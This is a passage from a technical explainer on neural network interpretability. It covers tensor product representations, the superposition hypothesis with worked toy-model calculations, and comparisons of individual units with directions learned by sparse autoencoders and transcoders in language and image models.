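With an apple at 0.3 and a pear at 0.4, the units have values (0.7, −0.1). Neither unit reaches a limit, so both strengths can be recovered. The two descriptions therefore agree in the range where the units behave linearly and differ outside it. The unit basis is then better for describing exactly how the network changes, though the pattern basis may still be better for describing what its states mean.

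*On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987) likewise treats concepts as patterns over many units, while single units have finer-grained meanings. On this view, a description in terms of concepts can be useful and approximately true without being exact. The change of coordinates from units to concepts also assumes that there are no more concepts than units. Otherwise, one activation vector could have several such descriptions.

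### The demand for structure

Adding the patterns for cats, chasing and dogs gives the same sum for "cats chase dogs" as for "dogs chase cats", so representing a thought takes more than representing which concepts are present. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this kind of problem into a general objection to connectionism. Anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that thoughts contain their constituents, as sentences contain words, and that mental processes are sensitive to how these constituents are combined. A network without such structure could be capable of one thought but not the other. If a network does have the structure, they argued, connectionism is only an account of how a brain implements a symbol system.

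Hinton suggested an answer in 1981, which he and his colleagues later repeated. The network should first combine each part with its role, then add up the combinations. The pattern for "cats as chasers" can be quite different from the pattern for cats alone, and need not contain it.

Smolensky (1990) formalized this idea as the tensor product representation. He hoped networks could avoid the brittleness of symbolic AI, but only if they had a natural way to do what makes symbols powerful. In his scheme, a structure is a set of fillers, such as cats and dogs, each bound to a role, such as chaser or chased. Each filler has a vector $f$ and each role has a vector $r$. Their tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table containing the product of each entry of $f$ with each entry of $r$.

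Let cats be (1, 2) and dogs (3, 1), and let the chaser role be (1, 1) and the chased role (1, −1). Then "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the animals gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

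so the two thoughts have different representations. To find out who is chasing in the first one, multiply each row by the chaser role, add the results and divide by 2, the squared length of the role vector. This gives (1, 2), the vector for cats. The same calculation with the chased role gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. Multiplying by the role vectors themselves is exact here because they are at right angles. If they weren't, the calculation would need a different vector to read out each role, and such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. No single entry of the table stands for cats, dogs or either role.

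Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that this isn't real constituent structure. A written sentence contains the word "cats", whereas the table with entries 4, −2, 3 and 1 doesn't contain the vector (1, 2). They doubted that constituents that aren't present could cause anything. Another problem is that an ordinary network doesn't have to bind fillers to roles this way, even if a designer can build one that does.

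*Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* attributes much of the binding problem to the assumption that every combination needs its own unit. If many units each respond to several combinations, to varying degrees, their overall pattern of activity can show what goes with what. Such a code may work without having separate vectors for roles that an analyst could find.

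### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Whether ordinary training produces this structure is an empirical question. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which appeared in August 2026, Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky himself looked for it with a method called DISCOVER. The researcher first proposes a set of roles. DISCOVER then learns vectors for the fillers and roles, a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$, so that

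$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

comes as close as possible to the network's own activation vector for each input. Finally, the researcher puts this substitute into the network and checks whether it still gives the right answer.

McCoy and colleagues began with networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They used four architectures, including a recurrent network, which reads the letters one at a time, and two kinds of transformer. One set of roles, which gives each letter's position from both ends of the list, worked for all of them. With the substitutes in place, average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 combinations of architecture and task and above 99% in the other 11.

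The fit depended on the choice of roles and on the task. Treating the list as an unordered bag of letters failed on all three tasks but worked for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, which doesn't depend on the original order. Roles based on each letter's neighbours did worse than roles based on its position from both ends, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 position roles.

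They then studied seven language models. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to recover the words of a list or sentence from the activation vector at the full stop after it. Again, positions from both ends gave good substitutes. For complex sentences, the decoder did better with the substitutes than with the vectors it was trained on. At the middle layer of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b, the decoder's accuracy rose from 71% to 96%.

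McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model's own vectors have the same structure with noise added, and that the decoder learned to rely on that structure. That is plausible, but DISCOVER computes each substitute from the actual words and their positions, so it can restore information that the model's vector had blurred or lost. The 96% therefore doesn't measure what the model retained.

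A larger experiment tested whether GPT-OSS uses the structure when it performs tasks. The model did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of Python code and rewrote sentences in three ways. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input with substitutes at every layer. The best substitutes were built on the assumption that each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object". On every task, the model's average accuracy with these substitutes stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy.

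Since the researchers supplied the roles, their substitutes may have done some of the parsing for the model. Their edits to the model's own vectors are better evidence that it uses this structure. For example, in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the predicted vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the one for "polite" as the subject's adjective. GPT-OSS then usually answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

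These results undermine the claim that constituents in a tensor product can't cause anything. An analyst can change one constituent and predict the effect on the output, even though the change alters every number in the vector. Changing a word often worked almost as well when the analyst edited only that word's own vectors. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well with this restriction, which suggests that GPT-OSS spreads information about structure over more tokens than information about a word's identity.

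Edits could succeed even if the model doesn't bind fillers to roles. It might have a separate, unrelated direction for each pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", and subtracting one and adding the other would still work. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of DISCOVER's training, such as the letter C in third place, and then had it predict them. If the pairs were unrelated, DISCOVER could match the leftover letters to the empty places only by chance, which with three missing pairs means being right one time in six. It did clearly better than chance for nearly all the networks, except the interleaving transformer and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

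The fitted roles may contain more information than the network's own. A scheme that counts positions from both ends will also fit a network that counts only from the left, so a good fit shows that some tensor product matches the network's vectors, but not which one the network uses. The inputs followed fairly fixed templates, and the method does not explain how a network computes such vectors. It also does not compare units with directions. Because $W$ can absorb any rotation, DISCOVER would fit equally well whether or not the fillers and roles lined up with the axes.

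McCoy and colleagues conclude that some of the parts that drive a network's behaviour are combinations of filler and role vectors, and that interpretability methods should allow for this. Each combination has its own direction, but a plain list of those directions would hide how they are related. The experiment on lists used 300 nouns and 12 positions, which makes 3,600 combinations built from only 312 vectors. In GPT-2-XL, each activation vector has 1,600 entries, the fewest of the seven models, so the 3,600 directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

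## Superposition: more features than units

A layer with 1,600 units has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than that by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature also changes the readings of the features whose directions overlap with its own. If features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs, interference may be rare enough for the extra features to be worth it.

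Two mathematical results make superposition plausible. First, the number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide layer has room for far more features than units if small overlaps are acceptable. Second, work on compressed sensing shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements if most of the numbers are zero.

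*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea to early studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the current form of the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were the first to show clearly that training can produce superposition.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues made up the features themselves, so they knew exactly what the network had to represent. An input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths. Each strength is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A hidden layer with only $m$ dimensions, fewer than $n$, stores the input as $h = Wx$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, so $h$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The output layer tries to recover the input by reading along the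 same directions:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Training minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance $I_i$ of its feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

For an input with only one active feature, at strength 1, the errors are easy to write down. Added up over all the features that could be the active one, they come to

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2.$$

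The first sum is small if the network represents the features well. The second is the interference. Without ReLU, every overlap would cause an error, and Elhage and colleagues found that such a linear network never benefits from representing more than $m$ features. ReLU turns negative readings into zero, so negative overlaps cause no error when one feature is active at a time. A negative bias pushes small positive readings below zero, so ReLU removes those too.

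They trained this network on five features of unequal importance, with two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions that formed a pentagon.

### The pentagon by hand

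In this example, five directions of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered around the circle. The overlap is cos 72° = 0.309 between neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 between directions 144 degrees apart. Every output has a bias of −0.309.

If feature 1 is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours' readings are 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. Only the correct feature has a nonzero output, somewhat below its true strength.

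| Active at strength 1 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart. When both are active, the output for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes 0. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so its output after the bias is 0.309, although feature 2 is inactive. A better output layer couldn't fix this mistake, because the hidden vector for features 1 and 3 together is identical to the one for feature 2 alone at strength 0.618.

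The weak reading of a single feature is easier to correct. If the directions have length 1.203 and the bias is −0.447, the reading is exactly 1 for a feature at full strength but only 0.28 for one at half strength. The trained pentagons had slightly longer directions for this reason. The correction also raises the false reading of feature 2 from 0.309 to 0.447.

Whether the pentagon is worth using depends on how often several features are active together. Suppose all features are equally important, and each is independently active at strength 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise off. The table shows the expected total squared error of three arrangements. These calculations use the original pentagon and the best constant guess for each ignored feature.

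| $p$ | Two features at right angles, three ignored | Two antipodal pairs, one ignored | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 1.469 |
| 0.2 | 0.480 | 0.320 | 0.366 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.130 | 0.124 |
| 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.058 | 0.044 |

At $p = 0.5$, more than one feature is active on 81% of inputs, and ignoring three of the features works best. At $p = 0.05$, more than one is active on about 2% of inputs, and the pentagon has less than a third of the error of ignoring three features. The best arrangement changes in the same order as in the trained networks.

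### Is there a phase change?

Elhage and colleagues examined the switch between arrangements in the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The network can ignore one feature or store both as an antipodal pair, which loses both when they are active together. Suppose the features are on or off, each independently on with probability $p$, and the first has importance 1 and the second importance $I$. The expected loss is $I\,p(1-p)$ from ignoring the second, $p(1-p)$ from ignoring the first, and $(1+I)\,p^2$ from the antipodal pair. At $p = 0.1$, the pair has the lowest loss when $I$ is between 0.125 and 8. This range shrinks as $p$ grows and disappears at $p = 1/3$.

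When $I$ passes 0.125, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with freezing water, and their trained networks showed similarly sharp boundaries. But comparing only three fixed solutions guarantees a jump. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found that the best weights sometimes move smoothly from one arrangement to another. He also found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed, in which both features have a weight of about 0.71 and the network cannot distinguish them. It occurs when the features are important and not very sparse.

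Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI also replicated the basic results. Sachan reported that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so the exact boundaries are specific to this network. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more general account, which treats dimensions as a limited resource divided among features. Features each get part of a dimension if giving slightly more to any one of them would reduce the loss by the same amount. Features for which this reduction stays larger get a whole dimension, and those for which it stays smaller get none.

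Whether a feature counts as represented also depends on the decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as superposed only if their directions overlap and one decoder of a stated type can recover each of them to a stated accuracy. In an antipodal pair, the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature. A ReLU decoder explains about 95% if the features are either on or off and are active 5% of the time, and the share approaches 100% as they become sparser. In larger layers, a linear decoder that must work for every combination of active features needs a layer width nearly quadratic in the number active at once. More elaborate decoders, which search for the sparsest explanation of the activation vector, need a width that grows only slightly faster than that number. Such a decoder might recover features that the network's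 own next layer can't read in one step.

### Geometric arrangements

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions still formed simple shapes. To find them, Elhage and colleagues calculated the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself. For the pentagon, the denominator is $1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2 = 2.5$, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension and the five together use up both dimensions.

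As sparsity changed, the values of $D_i$ clustered at certain fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another spread out over a sphere. The network often divided its dimensions into small separate subspaces with one shape in each, and features in different subspaces didn't interfere with each other.

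Unequal features distort the shapes. In one experiment, a pentagon stretched as one feature became rarer, then collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions when that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Features that tended to occur together took directions at right angles if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side. The pentagon suggests a reason for this, because neighbouring features that are active together are both read as exactly 1, while features 144 degrees apart cancel each other out. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

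Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" of real networks, but they were more confident that superposition itself would generalise. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions an assumption behind both ideas, that each feature has a single direction.

### The overlaps as Simon's matrix

Like Simon's matrix of heat flow between cubicles, $W^\top W$ is a table of interactions, with features in place of cubicles. The entry for features $i$ and $j$ is how much one adds to the other's reading, before the bias and ReLU. For two antipodal pairs, the matrix is

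$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which separates completely into two blocks. The pentagon's matrix has no such blocks. Its largest overlaps are 0.809 in size, nearly as large as the 1s on the diagonal, so by Simon's test the five features would be one part.

However, heat flows through Simon's walls whenever the temperatures differ, whereas overlaps in the pentagon cause false signals or lost features only when several features are active. This suggests weighting each entry by how often both features are active. With $p = 0.05$, the diagonal entries become 0.05 and the largest overlaps become $0.809 \times 0.05^2$, or about 0.002, which is about 25 times smaller. With $p = 0.01$, the largest overlaps are over 100 times smaller than the diagonal entries. On average, then, each feature is nearly independent of the rest.

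The units don't separate in this way. If feature 1 lies along the first axis, the five directions are (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). Unit 1 is nonzero for all five features and unit 2 for four. Removing unit 2 would make feature 2 indistinguishable from feature 5, and feature 3 from feature 4. No rotation can fix this, because two axes can't line up with five directions. A network can therefore be nearly decomposable in features but not in units.

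This argument holds only for a particular distribution of inputs. At $p = 0.5$, the same pentagon has weighted overlaps only 2.5 times smaller than the diagonal, although no weight has changed. If features 1 and 3 always occurred together, the network would never recover either. Training tends to avoid such arrangements. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, where the features in each set were either all active or all inactive, the features within each set took directions almost at right angles to each other. But this adapts the network to the feature combinations in its training data, and it may fail on others.

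An attacker can search for such failures. Elhage and colleagues changed inputs by up to a tenth of their average length, choosing the changes that did the most damage. As superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes. They were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other explanations exist.

The average also doesn't distinguish a weak interaction from a strong but rare one. Simon's rooms affect each other slightly all the time. In the pentagon at $p = 0.05$, when feature 1 is active, there is a 10% chance that at least one of the two features 144 degrees away is active too, and feature 1 is then lost or badly weakened. Simon and Ando's result doesn't cover strong, rare interactions like this.

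In a large layer, small overlaps can add up. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. Ten other active features would disturb the reading of one feature by about 0.1, but 1,000 would disturb it by about 1, as much as the feature contributes. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) therefore assumes far fewer active features than units, and far fewer units than features. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues used this to argue that the number of recoverable features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, rather than exponentially, at a given sparsity.

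### Computing in superposition

So far the hidden layer has only stored features, but a useful network also has to compute new ones, and it may be able to use the same units for several of them. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which two units can compute as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. They trained 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features, though 40 units can compute only 20 if each unit is used for just one feature. When features were common, each unit helped compute a single feature's absolute value. As features became rarer, the units for less important features became polysemantic, and eventually all the units did.

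In one such network, two features share a unit unequally, with input weights such as 2 and −1/2 and output weights such as 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the unit outputs 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first answer and an error of 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the unit outputs 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to the second answer and an error of 0.25 to the first. Another unit cancels the large error by pushing the second answer below zero, and the output ReLU sets that answer to zero.

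Computing features in superposition appears to be harder than storing them. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that $n$ units can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features that are each the AND of two inputs (on only when both inputs are on), whereas the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that alternates layers computing ANDs with layers cleaning up the accumulated errors. With $d$ units per layer, it can imitate circuits about $d^{3/2}$ wide.

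Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, propose a mechanism called feature channel coding. Each new feature has a code, which is a set of units that all compute it. Suppose "A and B" uses units 1, 2 and 3, and "C and D" uses units 3, 4 and 5. Each unit adds up the inputs connected to it, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If A and B are on, units 1, 2 and 3 all output 1. If A and C are on, only unit 3 outputs 1. Unit 3 has the same output in both cases, so a later unit needs the whole code to distinguish them. It can add up the outputs of units 1, 2 and 3, subtract 2 and apply ReLU, which gives 1 for A and B and 0 for A and C.

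Adler and colleagues found similar codes in a trained network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units, which had to report whether any of eight pairs of inputs was on. One pair's code used six units and another's used four, and the two codes shared two units. Units with negative output weights helped cancel false alarms. With enough training data, the researchers could almost always work out which inputs belonged together from the first layer's weights alone. This is good evidence that ordinary training produces shared codes.

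It isn't evidence that training packs in more features than there are units. In larger tests with ANDs of four inputs, errors began to appear once the number of ANDs roughly reached the number of hidden units, whether there were 16, 32 or 64. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition, and they attribute the limit to the space the codes take up in the weights. With 32 units, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs, the weights have room for only about two full coding units per AND, which is about as many as the networks needed.

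Braun and colleagues (2025) introduced a network that appeared to compute ReLU separately for each of 100 features with only 50 hidden units, but Bhagat and colleagues (2025) traced its success to a connection that bypassed the units and mixed the inputs into the target. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed that connection in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Without it, the network trained on squared error computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50.

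They then trained it on the fourth power of the error instead. Errors of 1 on half the features and 0 on the rest have the same mean square as errors of 0.71 on all of them, but twice the mean fourth power, so the new loss is lower when errors are spread evenly. The network now computed all 100 features about equally well, with a loss about 26 times lower than that of the best solution they considered without superposition. Each feature activated a code of five to seven units, and each unit belonged to 10 to 12 codes. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, transferring one feature's activations to the other's code made the network output the other feature.

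Every exponent tested above 2 gave a similar solution. The way the loss treated large errors therefore determined whether the same 50 units computed in superposition. It isn't clear which case is closer to a language model, whose training loss is not a power of the error on each feature.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has units, some units have to respond to more than one feature. Units can also be polysemantic in this way when there are only as many features as units. For example, a layer with two units can represent cats and cars along the two diagonals of its activation space, so that both units respond to both features. A rotation would give each of these features its own unit, but no rotation can do that for every feature when there are more features than dimensions.

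The network trained to check eight pairs of inputs had 16 hidden units, enough to give each pair its own unit and avoid interference altogether. Yet one unit responded to four pairs. Adler and colleagues suspect this happens because many more solutions use overlapping codes than separate ones, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping solution and stay there. They haven't proved this, but the result shows that polysemanticity can arise without a shortage of units.

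Units may also combine properties because the calculation requires it. One way to multiply two numbers is to use

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\big((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big).$$

A network can approximate the two squares with ReLU units that respond to $x + y$ and $x - y$. For this calculation, the sum and difference may be better features than $x$ and $y$. Someone who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find that every unit responds to both, and might call the units polysemantic even though only two quantities are involved.

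Elhage and colleagues point out that polysemantic units are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges detected in early layers. The toy model predicts this pattern, so the pattern is better evidence for superposition than the existence of polysemantic units alone. It doesn't rule out the alternatives, since features could become less aligned with units in later layers for some other reason. To establish superposition in a trained network, researchers would have to identify more features than the layer has dimensions and show that the network can recover them. Elhage and colleagues could count the features in their toy model because they had chosen them.

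## Learned directions compared with units

Elhage and colleagues had a list of their toy model's features. No such list exists for a language model, so researchers train a second network to find candidate directions in the language model's activations. They can then compare these directions with the units of the same layer.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of latents, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. The encoder computes

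$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where each entry of $z$ is the strength of one latent. The decoder computes

$$\hat h = b + z_1 d_1 + \dots + z_m d_m,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is a shared offset. There are usually several times as many latents as units, so the directions don't form a basis, and the same activation vector can have many descriptions. Training chooses among them by minimising the average of

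$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + \dots + z_m).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The method builds on sparse coding, which Barez and colleagues trace to the 1990s.

In the pentagon, where two units store five features, feature 2 alone at strength 1 gives $h = (0.31, 0.95)$. A dictionary whose directions lie along the axes can rebuild this vector using two latents at strengths 0.31 and 0.95, for a penalty of $1.26\lambda$. A dictionary with a direction for feature 2 needs only one latent at strength 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty favours the feature direction.

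The same preference can lead to a wrong description. Features 1 and 3 together, each at strength 1, produce the same vector as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. The correct description has a penalty of $2\lambda$ and the wrong one only $0.618\lambda$, so the objective favours the wrong one.

The penalty also makes latents too weak, even when their directions are correct. If the dictionary has exactly the right direction for a feature of strength $s$, the best latent strength minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature at strength 1 gives a latent strength of 0.9, and a feature below 0.1 doesn't activate its latent. Two common variants avoid this shrinkage. TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ largest latents and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU autoencoders zero any latent below a learned threshold and leave the others unchanged.

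Optimizing this objective yields directions that reconstruct the activations $h$ using only a few at a time. The objective does not depend on what later layers do with $h$, so researchers need other evidence to show that the network uses these directions.

A transcoder imitates what an MLP layer computes instead of copying its activations. It reads the layer's input $x$, computes sparse latents $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, and predicts the layer's output as $W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. The language model stays frozen while the transcoder trains on up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) to trace circuits through MLP layers in a way that holds for every input. If one latent writes direction $d$ to the residual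 stream and a later latent reads the stream with weights $e$, the direct connection between them is $e \cdot d$, apart from any normalisation. With an autoencoder on each side of an MLP layer, the connection passes through the original units and varies with the input. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with autoencoders at three depths of the image generator FLUX.1, in its image and text streams separately, and found that transcoders achieved a similar or slightly better balance of sparsity and error in all six comparisons.

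### Which parts are easier to describe

Researchers have compared units with learned directions in three main ways. People can generally describe learned directions more readily than units. Accounting for a behaviour takes about the same number of units as learned directions. There is less evidence on how well an analyst can predict the effect of changing a unit or a learned direction, but some of it favours units.

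In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made an early comparison of units and latents, using a layer of 512 units in a small language model. One of the researchers rated a mix of 162 units and latents, using examples from across each one's range of activation, and found the latents much easier to interpret. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues point out that this result depends on a single rater.

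Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automatically scored the interpretability of directions in image classifiers. They took the five images that activated a direction most and averaged the perceptual similarity between them, using a standard measure. They checked this measure against existing experiments in which people chose which of two images would strongly activate a unit. In early layers, it agreed with people's choices with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, so they confined the rest of the analysis to an early layer of ResNet50.

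In that layer, 256 directions found by k-means clustering scored higher than the 256 units. They also scored higher than a sparse autoencoder, with an average of −0.0159 compared with the autoencoder's best of −0.0188, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. But people had judged only the units, not the learned directions. K-means groups images with similar activations, so its directions may have an advantage on a score that is higher for similar images, whether or not the network uses those directions.

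Colin and colleagues tested both kinds of part in three experiments with 481 participants in total. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a part strongly, nine that activated it weakly, and two new images. The participant then chose the new image that belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time. They tested 80 units from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16, another image classifier, and paired each unit with a learned direction.

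They found the directions with nonnegative matrix factorization, not sparse autoencoders. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and approximated the whole layer's activations on those images as $A \approx ZD^\top$, where neither $Z$ nor $D$ contains negative numbers. The ten columns of $D$ are the directions, and the entries of $Z$ are their strengths. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

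| Experiment | Units, correct choices | Learned directions, correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar image categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar image categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The last two experiments addressed a flaw in the original task. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, participants can reject a new picture of a monkey without recognising what the part detects. Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones, although they say this only partly solved the problem. Learned directions still had an advantage over units, and it was larger in deeper layers.

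ResNet50 was significantly easier to interpret than VGG16 with learned directions, but there was no significant difference with units, so a study of units alone would have missed ResNet50's advantage. In an earlier automated study of units, VGG16 scored slightly higher than ResNet50, with 89.3% against 87.4%.

Colin and colleagues attribute the contrast to greater superposition in ResNet50. They measured how closely a direction $d$ in a layer of $p$ units lies along a single axis:

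$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1/\|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of its entries and $\|d\|_2$ is its length. The score is 1 for a single unit and 0 for a direction spread evenly over all units. ResNet50's directions averaged 0.40 and VGG16's 0.45, so ResNet50's were more spread out. This is weak evidence of superposition, because cats and cars stored along the two diagonals of a two-unit layer would both score 0 even though the layer has exactly as many features as units.

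Each set of ten directions also came from images that already activated one unit, so the method may pick out one of that unit's several meanings without showing that a single dictionary for the whole layer would be equally clear. But the chosen directions influenced the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the units did, so their clarity didn't come from choosing unimportant directions.

### Strong activations, weak activations and rare phrases

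In language models, how good units look depends on which activations the rater sees. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), using open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The units in these models are slightly more complicated than the ones described so far, because each computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other. A unit's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, often for different reasons, so Shabalin and Piotrowski counted positive and negative outputs as separate parts.

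Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one part and ten that activated another, then asked it which of the two parts a further excerpt belonged to. When the excerpts came from the strongest activations, units in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder latents. When they came from the whole range of activations, units did noticeably worse. A label based on a unit's top examples may therefore be accurate for those examples but misleading for the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't run a systematic evaluation with people, so these scores may not match human ratings.

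They also tested whether a single unit or latent could detect a labelled property, such as the sentiment of a text. In all eight models, the best unit had a higher average AUC across 113 tasks than the best latent. The averages were 0.854 for units and 0.832 for latents in Gemma 3 4B. The gap was largest in Gemma 2 2B, at 0.851 against 0.780.

This result favours units less than it seems to, because a unit can distinguish the examples in a test without representing the property. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 word pairs such as "social security", comparing texts that contained the pair with texts that contained only one of its words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single unit reached an average AUC of 0.89, and eight units together reached 0.99. But the text that most strongly activated each chosen unit never contained its word pair, while the text that most strongly activated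 each chosen transcoder latent contained the pair 75.6% of the time. The units carry enough information to identify the phrase, but an analyst who wants a part that means "social security" will find it in the transcoder's dictionary.

The size of this advantage depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, latents from one kind of transcoder matched the phrase 21.7% of the time and latents from another only 2.6%, although the two had similar AUCs.

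### How few parts account for a behaviour

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora and colleagues (January 2026), compares units and latents by how many of each it takes to preserve a behaviour. The main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The researchers score each unit or latent by its estimated effect on this preference, keep the highest-scoring ones and fix the others at their average activations.

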